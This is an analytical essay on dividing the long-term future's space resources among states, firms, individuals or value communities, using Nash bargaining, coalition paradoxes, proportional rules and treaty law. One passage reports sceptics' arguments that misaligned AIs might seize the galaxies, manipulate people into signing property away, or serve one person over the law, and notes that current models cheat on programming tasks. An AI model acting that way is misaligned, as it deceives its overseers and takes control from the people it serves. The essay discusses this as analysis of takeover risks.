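# Nations, firms, individuals or value communities as the parties to dividing the long-term future

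## Dividing the future, and what it means to be a party

Almost all the matter and energy that people or their successors could use lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns any of it yet. If advanced AI makes it practical to settle space on a large scale, those with the means to go will have to race for these resources, fight over them or agree on a division. An agreement has to identify its parties, the actors that each count as one claimant, before it can assign them shares. The choice of parties isn't obvious, because the same eight billion people belong at once to states, companies, religions and schools of thought, and each person could also count as a party.

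Writing on the subject is recent and consists mostly of essays and scenarios, one of which, AI 2040, even includes auctions for galaxies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). An older precedent is the partition of the Americas. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and *Carving up the future* recalls that within 15 months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty dividing the land between them. They had no maps, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean. The peoples who already lived there were not parties to the treaty, and its one exemption, for territory under a Christian monarch, did not protect them.

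### What there is to divide

Physics limits how much of the universe there is to divide. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the region that a signal sent now could still reach the "affectable universe". It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. From an estimate of galaxy density, Ord calculates that it holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

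Spacecraft would reach less than light does. The distance they can cover falls in proportion to their speed, and the volume falls with the cube of that distance, so ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could get to only a thousandth of the matter. With round figures of 8 billion people and 193 member states of the United Nations, an equal division would come out like this:

| Top speed of travel | Galaxies within reach | Per person | Per state |
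|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 20 billion | 2.5 | about 104 million |
| Half the speed of light | 2.5 billion | about 0.3 | about 13 million |
| A tenth of the speed of light | 20 million | 1 for every 400 people | about 104,000 |

The per-person share in the top row is between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion stars. Galaxies differ enormously in size, so a real agreement would have to count stars or mass rather than galaxies. How much of the mass anyone could use is also very uncertain. Ord points out that dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. The figures also assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it doesn't, the affectable universe could be a very different size.

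There is little physical reason to hurry. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe out of reach, so a million-year delay would mean a loss of around 0.02%. The philosopher William MacAskill nevertheless expects a rush. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he guesses that widespread space settlement will begin perhaps a few years after people realise it is near. He thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab the resources holds them indefinitely.

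### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Whether a negotiated division beats that outcome depends on what each party would get if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point.

Suppose two parties, A and B, have 20 billion galaxies to divide, and each values its last galaxy as much as its first. If they do not agree, they race, which may be wasteful because each side has a reason to burn resources on launching more and faster probes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes this danger but calls the size of the loss unclear. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a race would waste half the galaxies, and that A, the stronger side, expects to end up with 8 billion and B with 2 billion. The disagreement point is then 8 billion and 2 billion, and an agreement would save the other 10 billion.

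A and B could share what they save according to the symmetric Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is the division that maximizes the product of their gains, where a party's gain is its share minus its fallback. If A receives *x* billion galaxies, B receives 20 − *x*, and the product is (*x* − 8) × (18 − *x*). An even split of 10 and 10 gives 2 × 8 = 16, and a split of 15 and 5 gives 7 × 3 = 21. The maximum is at 13 for A and 7 for B, where each side gains 5 and the product is 25.

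Nash proved in 1950 that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. It never selects an outcome if another available outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It treats parties in identical positions identically. It does not depend on the units in which a party measures its own benefit. And the outcome stays the same if some of the options the parties passed over become unavailable.

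"Symmetric" therefore means that each party's gains over the fallback count equally, though their shares can still be unequal. A gets nearly twice as much as B only because A would have done better in the race. The Nash solution takes the disagreement point as given, whether a party's advantage there comes from hard work, luck or a larger arsenal, so the result is not necessarily fair.

This gives everyone a motive to improve their position before the talks begin. MacAskill argues that a country or company could outgrow all the others without using force by seizing unclaimed resources within the solar system, since the sun puts out about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth. In the example above, if A raised its fallback from 8 billion to 10 billion galaxies while B's stayed at 2 billion, A's negotiated share would rise from 13 billion to 14 billion. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue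 on Permanent Inequality*, an essay on how pre-AI wealth might turn into permanent claims on space, raises the same worry that people who expect bargaining power to decide their share will spend the crucial years competing for it instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

The example also assumed that conflict wastes resources. Without that waste, the case for agreement rests on attitudes to risk. MacAskill argues that it is much better to have 80% of a very large pie for certain than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options yield 16 billion galaxies on average, so the certain share is better only for a party that values each additional galaxy less than the last. If having four times as many galaxies is only twice as good, for example, the gamble is worth the same to that party as a guaranteed 64% of the pie. It would then gain from any deal that guaranteed it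 more than 64%, which leaves plenty of room for agreement.

Most human wants probably behave like this, since nobody can enjoy a billion mansions. But *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* makes a good case that some do not. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and the years of life they can support rise almost in proportion to that energy. A party that wants as many years as possible, for itself or for others, will not settle for 64%. If both parties are like that and a fight would destroy nothing, agreement produces no gain to share, so there is nothing for the Nash solution to divide.

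### Who could be a party

MacAskill writes that the allocation of space resources "among countries, companies, or individuals" could shape the future for a very long time. These are three of the four obvious candidates, along with value communities. States already sign treaties and command armies. Companies build AI systems, and some also build rockets. Many people think that only individuals have claims in their own right.

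The fourth candidate is the value community, meaning people who share a view of what the future should contain, wherever they live. Its appeal comes from questions MacAskill raises about an equal division among persons, such as how to treat people who do not value owning distant star systems and how many of those systems should stay untouched as nature reserves. Someone who wants an unspoilt cosmos gains little from 2.5 galaxies to leave alone while the neighbours develop theirs. That person wants a say for everyone who shares the view. MacAskill also asks about past and future generations and about digital people, any of whom might have a claim that none of the four candidates captures well.

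Whether the parties are nations, firms, individuals or value communities matters a great deal under the Nash solution, because the rule weights each party equally, however many people it represents. Splitting one party in two or merging two into one can therefore change everyone's share.

### Party, weight, signatory, beneficiary

People who talk of "giving the future to states" or "giving everyone a share" tend to conflate four questions that can be answered independently: who counts as a party, how much weight each party gets, who negotiates and signs for it, and who ends up controlling or enjoying what it receives.

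Suppose that all 193 states sign a treaty dividing the affectable universe equally, and that one of them has 50 million people and a ruler who answers to nobody. The state is the party to the treaty, and its government is the signatory. The state receives about 104 million galaxies, which the ruler places in a fund that the ruling family controls, so the family is the beneficiary. The 50 million citizens have none of these roles, even though their country has received its full share.

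Suppose the only change is that each state is weighted by its population. This state's 50 million people are one 160th of humanity, so its share rises to 125 million galaxies. The extra 21 million or so go to the ruler, and the citizens still receive nothing. Only a rule about beneficiaries would help them, such as a clause requiring the state to hold its share in trust for named individuals and allowing someone outside the state to enforce it.

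The Nash solution can also weight the parties directly, by making some parties' gains count for more in the product. If A in the earlier example has three times B's weight, A takes three quarters of the 10 billion galaxies that agreement saves, and the division moves from 13 and 7 to 15.5 and 4.5. This weight is separate from A's stronger fallback, which already gave it a larger share when the weights were equal. A small nuclear-armed state, for example, has a strong fallback but would have hardly any weight under a headcount rule.

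The signatory and the beneficiary also differ in more ordinary settings. A guardian signs for a child. A company's board signs for the company, whose shareholders expect the proceeds, and some of those shareholders are pension funds that hold the shares for people who have never heard of the deal. The beneficiary can also change after everyone has signed. When post-Soviet Russia privatised its industry, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, so every citizen was a beneficiary at first. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* recalls that most sold their shares cheaply, and that within a decade control had concentrated in a few hands.

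### Will there be anything to negotiate?

Some people reject the idea of dividing the future because they expect property rights to disappear once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human or human institution) arrives. A land title or share certificate is a record that works because someone with enough power enforces it. The Aztecs' gold did not protect them from an invader with better weapons, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over every government on Earth.

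The sceptics then consider what different kinds of AI would do. An AI with aims that conflict with human ones will keep the galaxies for itself. Several such AIs might respect each other's holdings but not those of humans, much as states keep treaties with each other to avoid war. Even an AI that honoured every contract could persuade people to sign their property away. If the AI obeys one person, perhaps the head of the company that built it, that person has little reason to step aside when the board presents its legal claim. And if the AI cares about humanity as a whole, it has no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. In none of these cases, they conclude, would a share in an AI company secure its owner a galaxy.

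Defenders reply that the list leaves out a superintelligence that obeys the law and defers to existing institutions, whose leaders are mostly rich and would like to stay so. Present practice might lead to one, because AI developers already train their systems to follow a written specification, and some publish it. Anyone who wanted to put their own orders at the top of the specification would have to announce the change or draw the safety staff, the testers and much of the company into a conspiracy. The sceptics answer that present systems do not follow their specifications reliably, since they cheat on programming tasks, and that company heads are good at appointing loyal people. Neither side's argument is conclusive. Defenders generally treat the survival of property as one of several possibilities, and often as an unlikely one. Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2040, describes the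 futures that end in capture by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited plenty in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, from his newsletter Astral Codex Ten.

Another defence appeals to the AIs' own interests. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, proposes letting AI systems own property so that they have something to lose if the legal order collapses. Even when robbery would be easy, an owner who sees others lose their property by force has to fear being next. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi extends the point to killing, arguing that AIs that murdered or robbed humans would undermine a system that is extremely valuable to them. The argument works only if there are many AIs and none is dominant, since a single ruler would have nobody to fear. It also requires that AIs see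 human property and their own as parts of one system. The sceptics challenge that assumption with their comparison to treaties, and it is hard to say in advance who is right.

It may also be possible to build enforcement into the spacecraft themselves. A victim in one galaxy could wait millions of years for help from the next, so *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests that each craft leaving the solar system carry an AI to protect property claims and prevent a short list of catastrophes. The AI would remain stronger than anything the colonists could build, which would put overwhelming force on the side of the agreement. The proposal assumes that people can make such an AI trustworthy, which is much of what the sceptics doubt. Those who proposed it say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code.

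The objection mainly weakens the idea that today's holdings will automatically convert into galaxies. It applies much less to a fresh agreement between actors who each control powerful AI. The United States and China, for instance, might divide space because each could badly hurt the other, and neither would need a prior title. In such a deal, power affects the shares through the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without a deal. Most people on Earth could not obstruct anything, so their fallback would be zero. Yet in the two-party example, if B's fallback drops from 2 billion galaxies to zero, the Nash solution still gives B 6 billion, provided that B counts as a party. People without power therefore lose far more by not being counted as parties than by having no fallback.

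Everything that follows assumes a negotiated division of the future, in which at least two actors are strong enough to make agreement worthwhile for each other and AI systems carry out what they agree.

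## How the number and grouping of parties changes each share

In a hypothetical world of 100 people, three states have 60, 30 and 10 citizens. Ten of the people own the world's only two companies, with five owners each. The 100 people also form three value communities that cut across borders, with 50, 40 and 10 members. Everyone agrees to divide the resources of space equally among the parties, and each party will divide its share equally among its members. Nobody has any fallback, and the only open question is who the parties are.

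| Parties | Share of each party | Share of each person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 33.33% | 0.56% in the state of 60, 1.11% in the state of 30, 3.33% in the state of 10 |
| 100 persons | 1% | 1% |
| 2 companies | 50% | 10% for each of the 10 owners, nothing for the other 90 people |
| 3 value communities | 33.33% | 0.67% in the community of 50, 0.83% in the community of 40, 3.33% in the community of 10 |

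Every row divides the future equally among its parties. Ana lives in the largest state, owns a fifth of a company and belongs to the smallest value community. She gets 0.56% if the parties are states, 1% if they are persons, 3.33% if they are value communities and 10% if they are companies, which is eighteen times her share as a citizen. Her neighbour Ben owns no part of a company and belongs to the largest value community. He gets the same shares as Ana if the parties are states or persons, but 0.67% if they are value communities and nothing if they are companies. Ana has good reason to argue for companies and Ben for persons, and both can truthfully say they are asking for equal treatment.

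### Merging and splitting

The equal parts in the table follow from the symmetric Nash solution. When nobody has a fallback, a party's gain is its share, and the product of shares that add up to 100% is greatest when they are equal. Three parties therefore get a third each. If two of them merge, the two remaining parties get half each, so each partner in the merger ends up with a quarter. Each partner loses a quarter of its original share, while the third party's share rises from a third to a half.

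The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. It is a paradox because people usually expect to gain strength by joining forces. The same happens with larger numbers: if *k* of *n* parties merge, their combined share falls from *k*/*n* to 1/(*n* − *k* + 1), unless all *n* merge. If nine of ten parties merge, for example, their share falls from 90% to 50%.

Splitting has the opposite effect. A party that splits into *m* parties raises its total share from 1/*n* to *m*/(*n* + *m* − 1). Suppose the state of 60 people splits into six provinces of 10, and each becomes a party as a separate state. The eight parties now get 12.5% each. The six provinces together hold 75%, up from 33.33%, and each of their citizens has 1.25%. The share of each citizen falls from 1.11% to 0.42% in the middle state and from 3.33% to 1.25% in the smallest.

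The middle state would then want to split too. If it forms three provinces of ten people each, the world has ten parties of ten people and everyone gets 1%. A race to split therefore leads back to equal shares per person, provided every party can divide down to its individual members and no further, a limit that copying digital minds would remove.

### What a merged party gives up

Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, extended the Nash solution to bargaining between groups. They treat each group as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members, and apply the Nash solution both between groups and within each group. If two of three parties form a group, the group gets half and each member gets a quarter, as if each member had half the weight of a lone party. They show that forming a group does not benefit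 its members in "pure bargaining", where nobody gains anything unless every player agrees.

Their explanation is that each player starts with a "right to talk" and that players who merge give up all but one of these rights, which strengthens the outsiders. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) makes this vague phrase exact by treating it as the right to make a proposal.

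Vidal-Puga's bargaining game has two stages. First, a randomly chosen member of each group proposes a division of everything, and the other members vote on it. Then one group's proposal is picked at random, and the remaining groups accept or reject it. If they reject it, the players either start again or continue without the group that proposed it. In an earlier version of the game, every group's proposal was equally likely to be picked, so a pair had no better chance than a single outsider. In the 2005 version, the chance is proportional to group size. A pair's proposal is picked two times out of three, and each person is as likely to make the decisive offer as before the merger. In the simple three-way division, everyone then keeps a third, and the paradox disappears.

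Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If each player values the last unit as much as the first, and the members of a group can sign a contract to share their winnings but still bargain individually, forming the group changes nothing. The loss comes from merging several bargaining seats into one. When space is divided under the Nash solution, an alliance therefore loses nothing by coordinating its positions if its members keep their seats, but a federation that takes a single seat can lose a great deal.

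### When merging pays

Merging can also be profitable, and the belief that unity is strength usually comes from situations that are not pure bargaining. Suppose Z needs a launch site to reach other galaxies, and X and Y each own one that would be enough. If X asks for too much, Z can turn to Y, so the two owners will undercut each other until the price is low. If they merge, Z has only one seller to deal with, and the symmetric Nash solution gives the merged owners half of what the launches are worth.

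An agreement on space could resemble either case. If every party can block it, the situation is one of pure bargaining, and parties that merge lose part of their combined share. But the strong parties may be able to do without any one weak party, though not without all of them. The weak parties then have a reason to unite, because otherwise the strong can make them compete to be included.

Merging benefits the partners more reliably if they keep their separate rights to make proposals. Vidal-Puga tests this on an example in which three players can produce 5.19 units together, any pair can produce something on its own, and private information limits what players 1 and 2 can do without player 3. Players 1 and 2 each expect 1.135 units if they bargain separately. Merging lowers this to 1.125 if they share a single right to make proposals, but raises it to 1.167 if they keep both rights.

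A group can also gain by making itself a tougher bargainer. In Imai's example, one player values every unit equally, while two others value each additional unit less than the last, so that four times as much is only twice as good. The Nash solution gives the first player half and the others a quarter each, because people who are easily satisfied settle for less. If those two appoint one of themselves to bargain for both, their joint share drops from a half to a third. If they instead keep both seats and sign a contract that pays one of them in proportion to the square of the pair's winnings, doubling those winnings is worth exactly twice as much to him. He then bargains as hard as the first player, and the pair's joint share rises to two thirds. The lone player might be able to do the same by bringing in an outsider, so the advantage may not last.

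In Yoo and Sethi's *Group Bargaining*, a model of two countries negotiating a treaty, the size of a group does not affect the total it can expect to win, but the way it ratifies a deal does. A stricter ratification requirement raises the total, presumably because the other side has to offer enough to satisfy more people, and it also makes the division inside the group more equal. Handing the negotiation to delegates lowers the total.

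### Joint bargaining in the laboratory

*Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* (Berninghaus, Güth and Keser, CIRANO, 1999) tests whether people bargain the way these models assume. Students playing X and Y could each divide 97 points with player Z, or they could merge, divide 194 points with Z and split their joint share equally. If X's separate negotiation failed, X got nothing, and if Y's failed, Y got 24 points. Z got 11 for each failed negotiation. If the joint negotiation failed, the merged pair got 36 and Z got 22.

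The Nash solution predicts 43 points for X, 55 for Y and 96 for Z if X and Y bargain separately. If X and Y merge, it predicts 52 each for them and 90 for Z. X should therefore want to merge and Y should refuse. A merger needed both votes, so none should happen.

The experiment ran in Karlsruhe in 8 sessions of 18 students, which gave 16 independent groups of nine. The students kept their roles for 20 rounds. Partners were drawn at random within each group of nine every round, so the same students could meet again. In every round, each student submitted an opening demand and a bottom line for each kind of negotiation. X and Y also voted on whether to merge.

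X and Y merged in 40% of cases. X players voted for the merger 77% of the time and Y players 51% of the time, although Y players stood to lose from it. Merging did not significantly change what X and Y earned, but Z earned 14.83 points less, more than twice the predicted loss of 6. Negotiations broke down in 22.66% of cases with a merged pair, against 11.63% when X and Y bargained separately. On average, the three players together earned about 16 points less per round after a merger.

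Berninghaus and colleagues suspect that the students who voted to merge were simply the tougher bargainers. The version published later, *Unity suggests strength* (2003), attributes Z's loss to more frequent conflicts, which it traces to the merged side's higher ambitions.

The experiment does not test Harsanyi's case directly, because Z negotiated over two separate pots when X and Y stayed apart, and the rules gave a merged pair 12 points more to fall back on than X and Y had separately. *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* (Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler, 2002), an earlier study by the same group, shows that merging could raise, lower or leave unchanged the pair's theoretical earnings, depending on the contracts available and the payoffs from conflict. Participants reacted to these differences, but not in the way the Nash solution predicts. For a division of space, the more worrying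 result is that talks in the later experiment broke down more often with fewer, larger parties, even though such parties may look easier to negotiate with, and failed talks about the future could mean a war.

### Strong fallbacks do not remove the effect

So far, nobody in the 100-person world has had anything to fall back on if the parties fail to agree. Once military or economic strength is included, it might seem to settle the shares regardless of the number of seats.

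Suppose three parties would get 40, 20 and 5 out of 100 without an agreement, so an agreement saves 35. The symmetric Nash solution gives each party its fallback plus a third of the 35, which makes 51.67, 31.67 and 16.67. Now suppose the first party splits into two halves, each with a fallback of 20, and the other fallbacks stay the same. Four parties now share the 35, so each gains 8.75. The two halves get 28.75 each, or 57.5 together, which is almost 6 more than before. The split alone lowers the other parties' shares to 28.75 and 13.75.

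The first party would also get 57.5 if its two rivals merged, because it would then take half of the 35 instead of a third. If it split into ten parties, they would together get 69.17. It could never get more than 75, because the number of parties affects only the division of the 35 that an agreement saves, and the other two always keep their fallbacks of 20 and 5.

How parties are counted therefore matters most where conflict would be very wasteful, and for people whose fallback is close to zero, since nearly everything they receive comes from what the agreement saves. The example also assumes that the two halves of a divided party are together exactly as strong as the whole. A country that split its army in two might well weaken its fallback, which would be a reason not to split.

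### Copies of a party act as weights

Splitting a party has the same effect as giving it more weight. In the example from the previous section, A and B had fallbacks of 8 and 2 billion galaxies, and an agreement saved 10 billion. Suppose three parties with the same interests take A's place and divide its fallback between them. If they gain *G* billion galaxies altogether, each gains *G*/3, and the Nash solution maximizes the product (*G*/3)³ × (10 − *G*), which is greatest when *G* is 7.5. The three parties then have 15.5 billion galaxies in total and B has 4.5 billion, the same result as leaving A whole and giving it three times B's weight.

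Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved the general result for two parties with fixed fallbacks. Dropping Nash's condition that parties in identical positions be treated identically, while keeping his other conditions, leaves a family of weighted solutions. The symmetric rule produces exactly these solutions when the parties are copied. A state that demands three seats is therefore asking for the same thing as one that demands triple weight.

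One possible fix is to give a merged party the combined weight of its parts, so that two out of three equal parties can merge and still get two thirds. In the 100-person world, weighting each state by its population gives the states 60%, 30% and 10%. Each person then has 1%, and moving a border doesn't change that. But somebody has to choose the weights, and they have to be based on something that stays the same when parties split or merge.

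### Rules that are proof against splitting and merging

Economists have studied this problem mainly through bankruptcy, where a court divides what is left of a firm among creditors with different claims. One well-known method pays every creditor the same amount, but never more than they are owed. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, show how creditors can exploit it. With claims of 1, 3 and 3 and 6 to divide, the method pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of claim to the first before the division, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. The first two creditors now get 4 between them instead of 3.5, so a side payment from the first to the second can leave both better off.

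The proportional rule prevents this. It gives each party

share = (party's claim ÷ sum of all claims) × amount to divide.

Together, the first two creditors get 6 × 4/7, or about 3.43, no matter how they split their combined claim of 4 or whether they appear as one creditor, two or twenty.

*A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill 1980, published in a journal in 1982) shows that the proportional rule is the only one with this property, given some modest conditions. The rule must hand out the whole amount and ignore the parties' names, a tiny change in the claims must not make the awards jump, and removing a party with no claim must not change anyone else's award.

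Later economists found that some of these conditions were unnecessary. In the version by Ju and colleagues, it is enough that no two parties can gain by merging, no party can gain by splitting in two, the rule hands out everything, and awards are limited in at least one direction. The theorem requires at least three potential parties, a single kind of claim, and a rule that can handle any distribution of a given total of claims.

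The proof holds fixed the total of all claims and the amount to divide. If parties can never gain by merging or splitting, a claim of 5 must receive exactly as much as claims of 2 and 3 together, and the same must hold for every other pair of claims. The award, as a function *f* of the claim, therefore satisfies *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Unless the function fluctuates wildly, it must be a straight line through zero, so every unit of claim receives the same amount.

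Equal division is safe only when the list of parties is fixed. Nobody can then gain by transferring claims, because claims don't affect the shares. Ju and colleagues show that, with a fixed list, only the proportional rule and equal division meet a longer set of conditions. If the list is open, equal division fails because a newly created party with no people and no property would still get a full share. Negotiators who want equal shares for states or companies must therefore close the list before anyone has time to split, and defend the closing date they choose.

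These theorems are about dividing a fixed amount according to claims, and they ignore what the parties could get by refusing. In the 100-person world, suppose that the state of 10 could secure 40% of the resources by force. It will not sign an agreement that gives it only 10%, in proportion to its population. The other states could offer to apply the proportional rule only to the resources an agreement saves by avoiding conflict. If they could secure 25% between them by force, an agreement saves 35%, and the small state gets its 40% plus a tenth of 35%, or 43.5%. Most of that share still comes from its military power. Under this rule too, a party gains nothing by splitting, as long as the amount it could secure by force is divided among its parts.

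### The dispute over what to measure

The proportional rule divides shares according to a claim, and the theorems do not determine what that claim should be. If the claim is one unit per person, everyone in the 100-person world gets 1%. If it is company capital, the ten owners get everything, and the split between them depends on what each company is worth. If one company is worth nine times as much as the other, its five owners get 18% each and the other five get 2% each. Under both rules, parties cannot gain by splitting or merging.

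Combining several kinds of claim does not settle the shares either. Ju and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, where the rule applies the proportional formula separately to each kind of claim and takes a weighted average of the results. Suppose the largest state has 60% of the people but only 20% of the capital. It gets 60% if only people count, 20% if only capital counts, and 40% if they count equally. The weights may depend on the total of each kind of claim and on the amount to divide, but not on how the claims are spread among the parties. The theorem does not otherwise restrict the weights, so it allows any share from 20% to 60%.

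Bankruptcy courts avoid this argument because the law has already settled it. Bondholders, for example, come before shareholders. Ju and colleagues show that a complete ranking of this kind determines all the weights. No law ranks people against capital for dividing galaxies, so the parties would have to negotiate the ranking, and each would favour the measure on which it scores well.

Some claims are also easier to inflate than others. The theorem protects a rule against parties that rearrange existing claims, but not against parties that create new ones. A headcount rule rewards a state for having more people, and a capital rule rewards a company for reporting a higher valuation. If a rule counts value systems separately from the people who hold them, even defining the claim is hard, because two nearly identical systems might deserve two shares or one.

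### Would later trade undo the first division?

The initial division might seem not to matter much, because owners can trade resources afterwards. For example, the owner of a galaxy can sell it to someone who can make better use of it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, that markets reallocate resources until they reach the people who value them most, whoever had them first. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates its market today.

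They also appeal to the Coase theorem from economics. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone is fully informed, people will trade their way to an efficient use of resources no matter who held the rights at the start. AI should bring the world closer to those conditions by making it cheaper to find partners, check quality and enforce contracts.

But the theorem is about how people use resources, not who is rich. Suppose a galaxy is worth 10 to Ana, who wants to build in it, and 4 to Ben, who would leave it alone. If Ana owns it, she builds, and Ben has nothing. If Ben owns it, he sells it to her for, say, 7, and she still builds. Ana builds in both cases, but whether Ben has 7 or nothing depends on who owned the galaxy first. If companies were the parties, the 90 people without shares in a company would have nothing to sell. They could not count on wages either if AI could do all the work.

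Goldstein and Salib write that when bargaining is very easy, the remaining question is largely "who starts with what". They also accept that monetary efficiency can differ from welfare, and they recommend taxes and transfers to correct the difference. That requires a government with power over the owners, as does their example of Standard Oil, which the United States broke up. If a treaty made a few companies or states the owners of nearly everything, it is not obvious who would be strong enough to tax them.

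They object to dividing space equally among all persons because scattered ownership makes trade expensive and lets individual owners hold out for a high price. They would prefer clear, medium-sized bundles of property rights, even if these go to whoever seizes the resources first. This objection is serious today, but it is much weaker if AI makes bargaining almost free, as they expect.

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are also optimistic about trade, within limits. Their *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) lists several reasons why owners might exchange resources even in a technologically mature world. Some will want rocky planets to live on, and others will want to preserve beautiful regions. Some will care more about the solar system than about distant galaxies, want their resources sooner, or accept more risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve two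 sets of values. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise.

They argue that such trades are unlikely between parties whose values are linear and patient. Such a party wants as much as possible, values the last galaxy as much as the first, and does not mind when it gets them. If two such parties want incompatible things, moving a galaxy from one to the other helps the recipient exactly as much as it hurts the giver. Having similar outlooks does not necessarily make trade easier. Two believers who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because both want the same resources for worship and no use of those resources can honour both gods.

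In the 100-person world, the smallest value community gets 10% of the resources if the parties are persons and 33.33% if they are value communities. How much this difference matters to its members depends on what they want. If they only want to keep the Milky Way unspoilt, it hardly matters. Even 10% of 20 billion galaxies is 2 billion, far more than they should need to buy out the other owners of a single galaxy, as long as those owners are willing to sell. But if they want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives, and the other communities have equally unlimited plans, nobody will sell to them at a price worth paying. They will then keep the share they started with, and they will achieve more than three times as much with 33.33% as with 10%.

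Few people today care about resources on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill think more people might come to, because those who are already enormously rich will turn to the wants that are hardest to satisfy, and because reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could lead more people to care. This is speculative, but if it happened, the first division would matter more as everyone grew richer.

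Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument treats the total as fixed. One civilization could specialize in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would benefit from sharing the results, even if each wanted as much as possible. Cooperation could also speed up settlement, and every year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates that this loss is tiny. Better engines could matter a great deal, because raising the top speed of spacecraft from half the speed of light to nearly the speed of light would put about eight times as many galaxies within reach.

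That is a strong answer to the claim that such parties would have nothing to trade, but trade might not undo the first division. If everyone shares the new engines, all holdings might grow eightfold, and someone with 0.56% of the old total would still have 0.56% of the new one. The parties could also bargain over how to divide the gains, and those with more galaxies to reach could offer more for a faster engine. Anyone who started with nothing would depend on the owners' generosity.

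## States as the parties

Most detailed plans for sharing the gains from advanced AI make governments the parties. The usual argument is that states can sign treaties and make people obey them, that international law already deals with states, and that a division states reject will not last. These premises are largely true, but they support a narrower conclusion than people usually draw.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, every state can conclude treaties, and a treaty still binds a state after the government that signed it has lost office. A state also has courts, police and tax collectors to make its own companies and citizens comply. No religion or school of thought has comparable means. Making other states comply is harder, because no higher authority can force them to. Astral Codex Ten cites arms control as a warning: New START, the last treaty limiting American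 and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A division of galaxies would have to hold for far longer, so an agreement between states is of little use unless AI systems can enforce it.

Powerful states can refuse to join a division they dislike, or get its terms rewritten. A 1982 UN convention on the law of the sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an international authority to manage them. The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on those terms. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the seabed rules, largely to meet these objections, but the United States still did not ratify the convention. The 1979 Moon Agreement applied the same idea to the Moon and the rest of the solar system. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and the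 agreement has had little practical effect.

These cases show that a few strong states have a veto. A division of space would go ahead even if Tuvalu rejected it. The ability to sign and enforce an agreement also qualifies a government only as a signatory. It could sign for its citizens, each as a separate party, and use the same courts and police to deliver their individual shares.

### What the Outer Space Treaty gives states and denies them

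The second premise rests mainly on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose full title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. More than 110 states have joined it. It gives every state the right to explore and use space without discrimination, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. A state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over the craft and its crew. Whoever owned the craft on Earth still owns it after it lands on a celestial body, along with anything they build there.

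The treaty also places private actors under states. A company needs a state's authorization and continuing supervision, and that state is internationally responsible for what the company does. If a launch damages another country or its citizens, the state that launched the object or whose territory it was launched from is liable.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. States may not place weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, or build military bases there. They must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and the treaty calls this activity "the province of all mankind".

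A new treaty that gave each state about 104 million galaxies would therefore conflict with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. But a state might get most of the value without claiming any territory. Suppose its probes turn the planets of a distant star into solar collectors and computers. The state could say that it was using the system and that it owned what it had built, both of which the Outer Space Treaty permits. Other states would reply that consuming a planet is appropriation by means of use. The treaty does not define when use becomes appropriation. MacAskill notes in an essay for Forethought that it is unclear even which private uses would violate the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction.

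States could amend the treaty, but an amendment takes effect only once a majority of the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. The others would remain under the old terms and keep their right of access to every galaxy that the majority had assigned to someone else. Any party can also withdraw on one year's notice.

The treaty was open to all states equally, but it gave three of them a special role in bringing it into force. Five governments had to ratify it first, including the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States. Since the treaty assigns no shares, it has no rule for weighing large states against small ones, and negotiators would have to look elsewhere for one.

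### One state, one share

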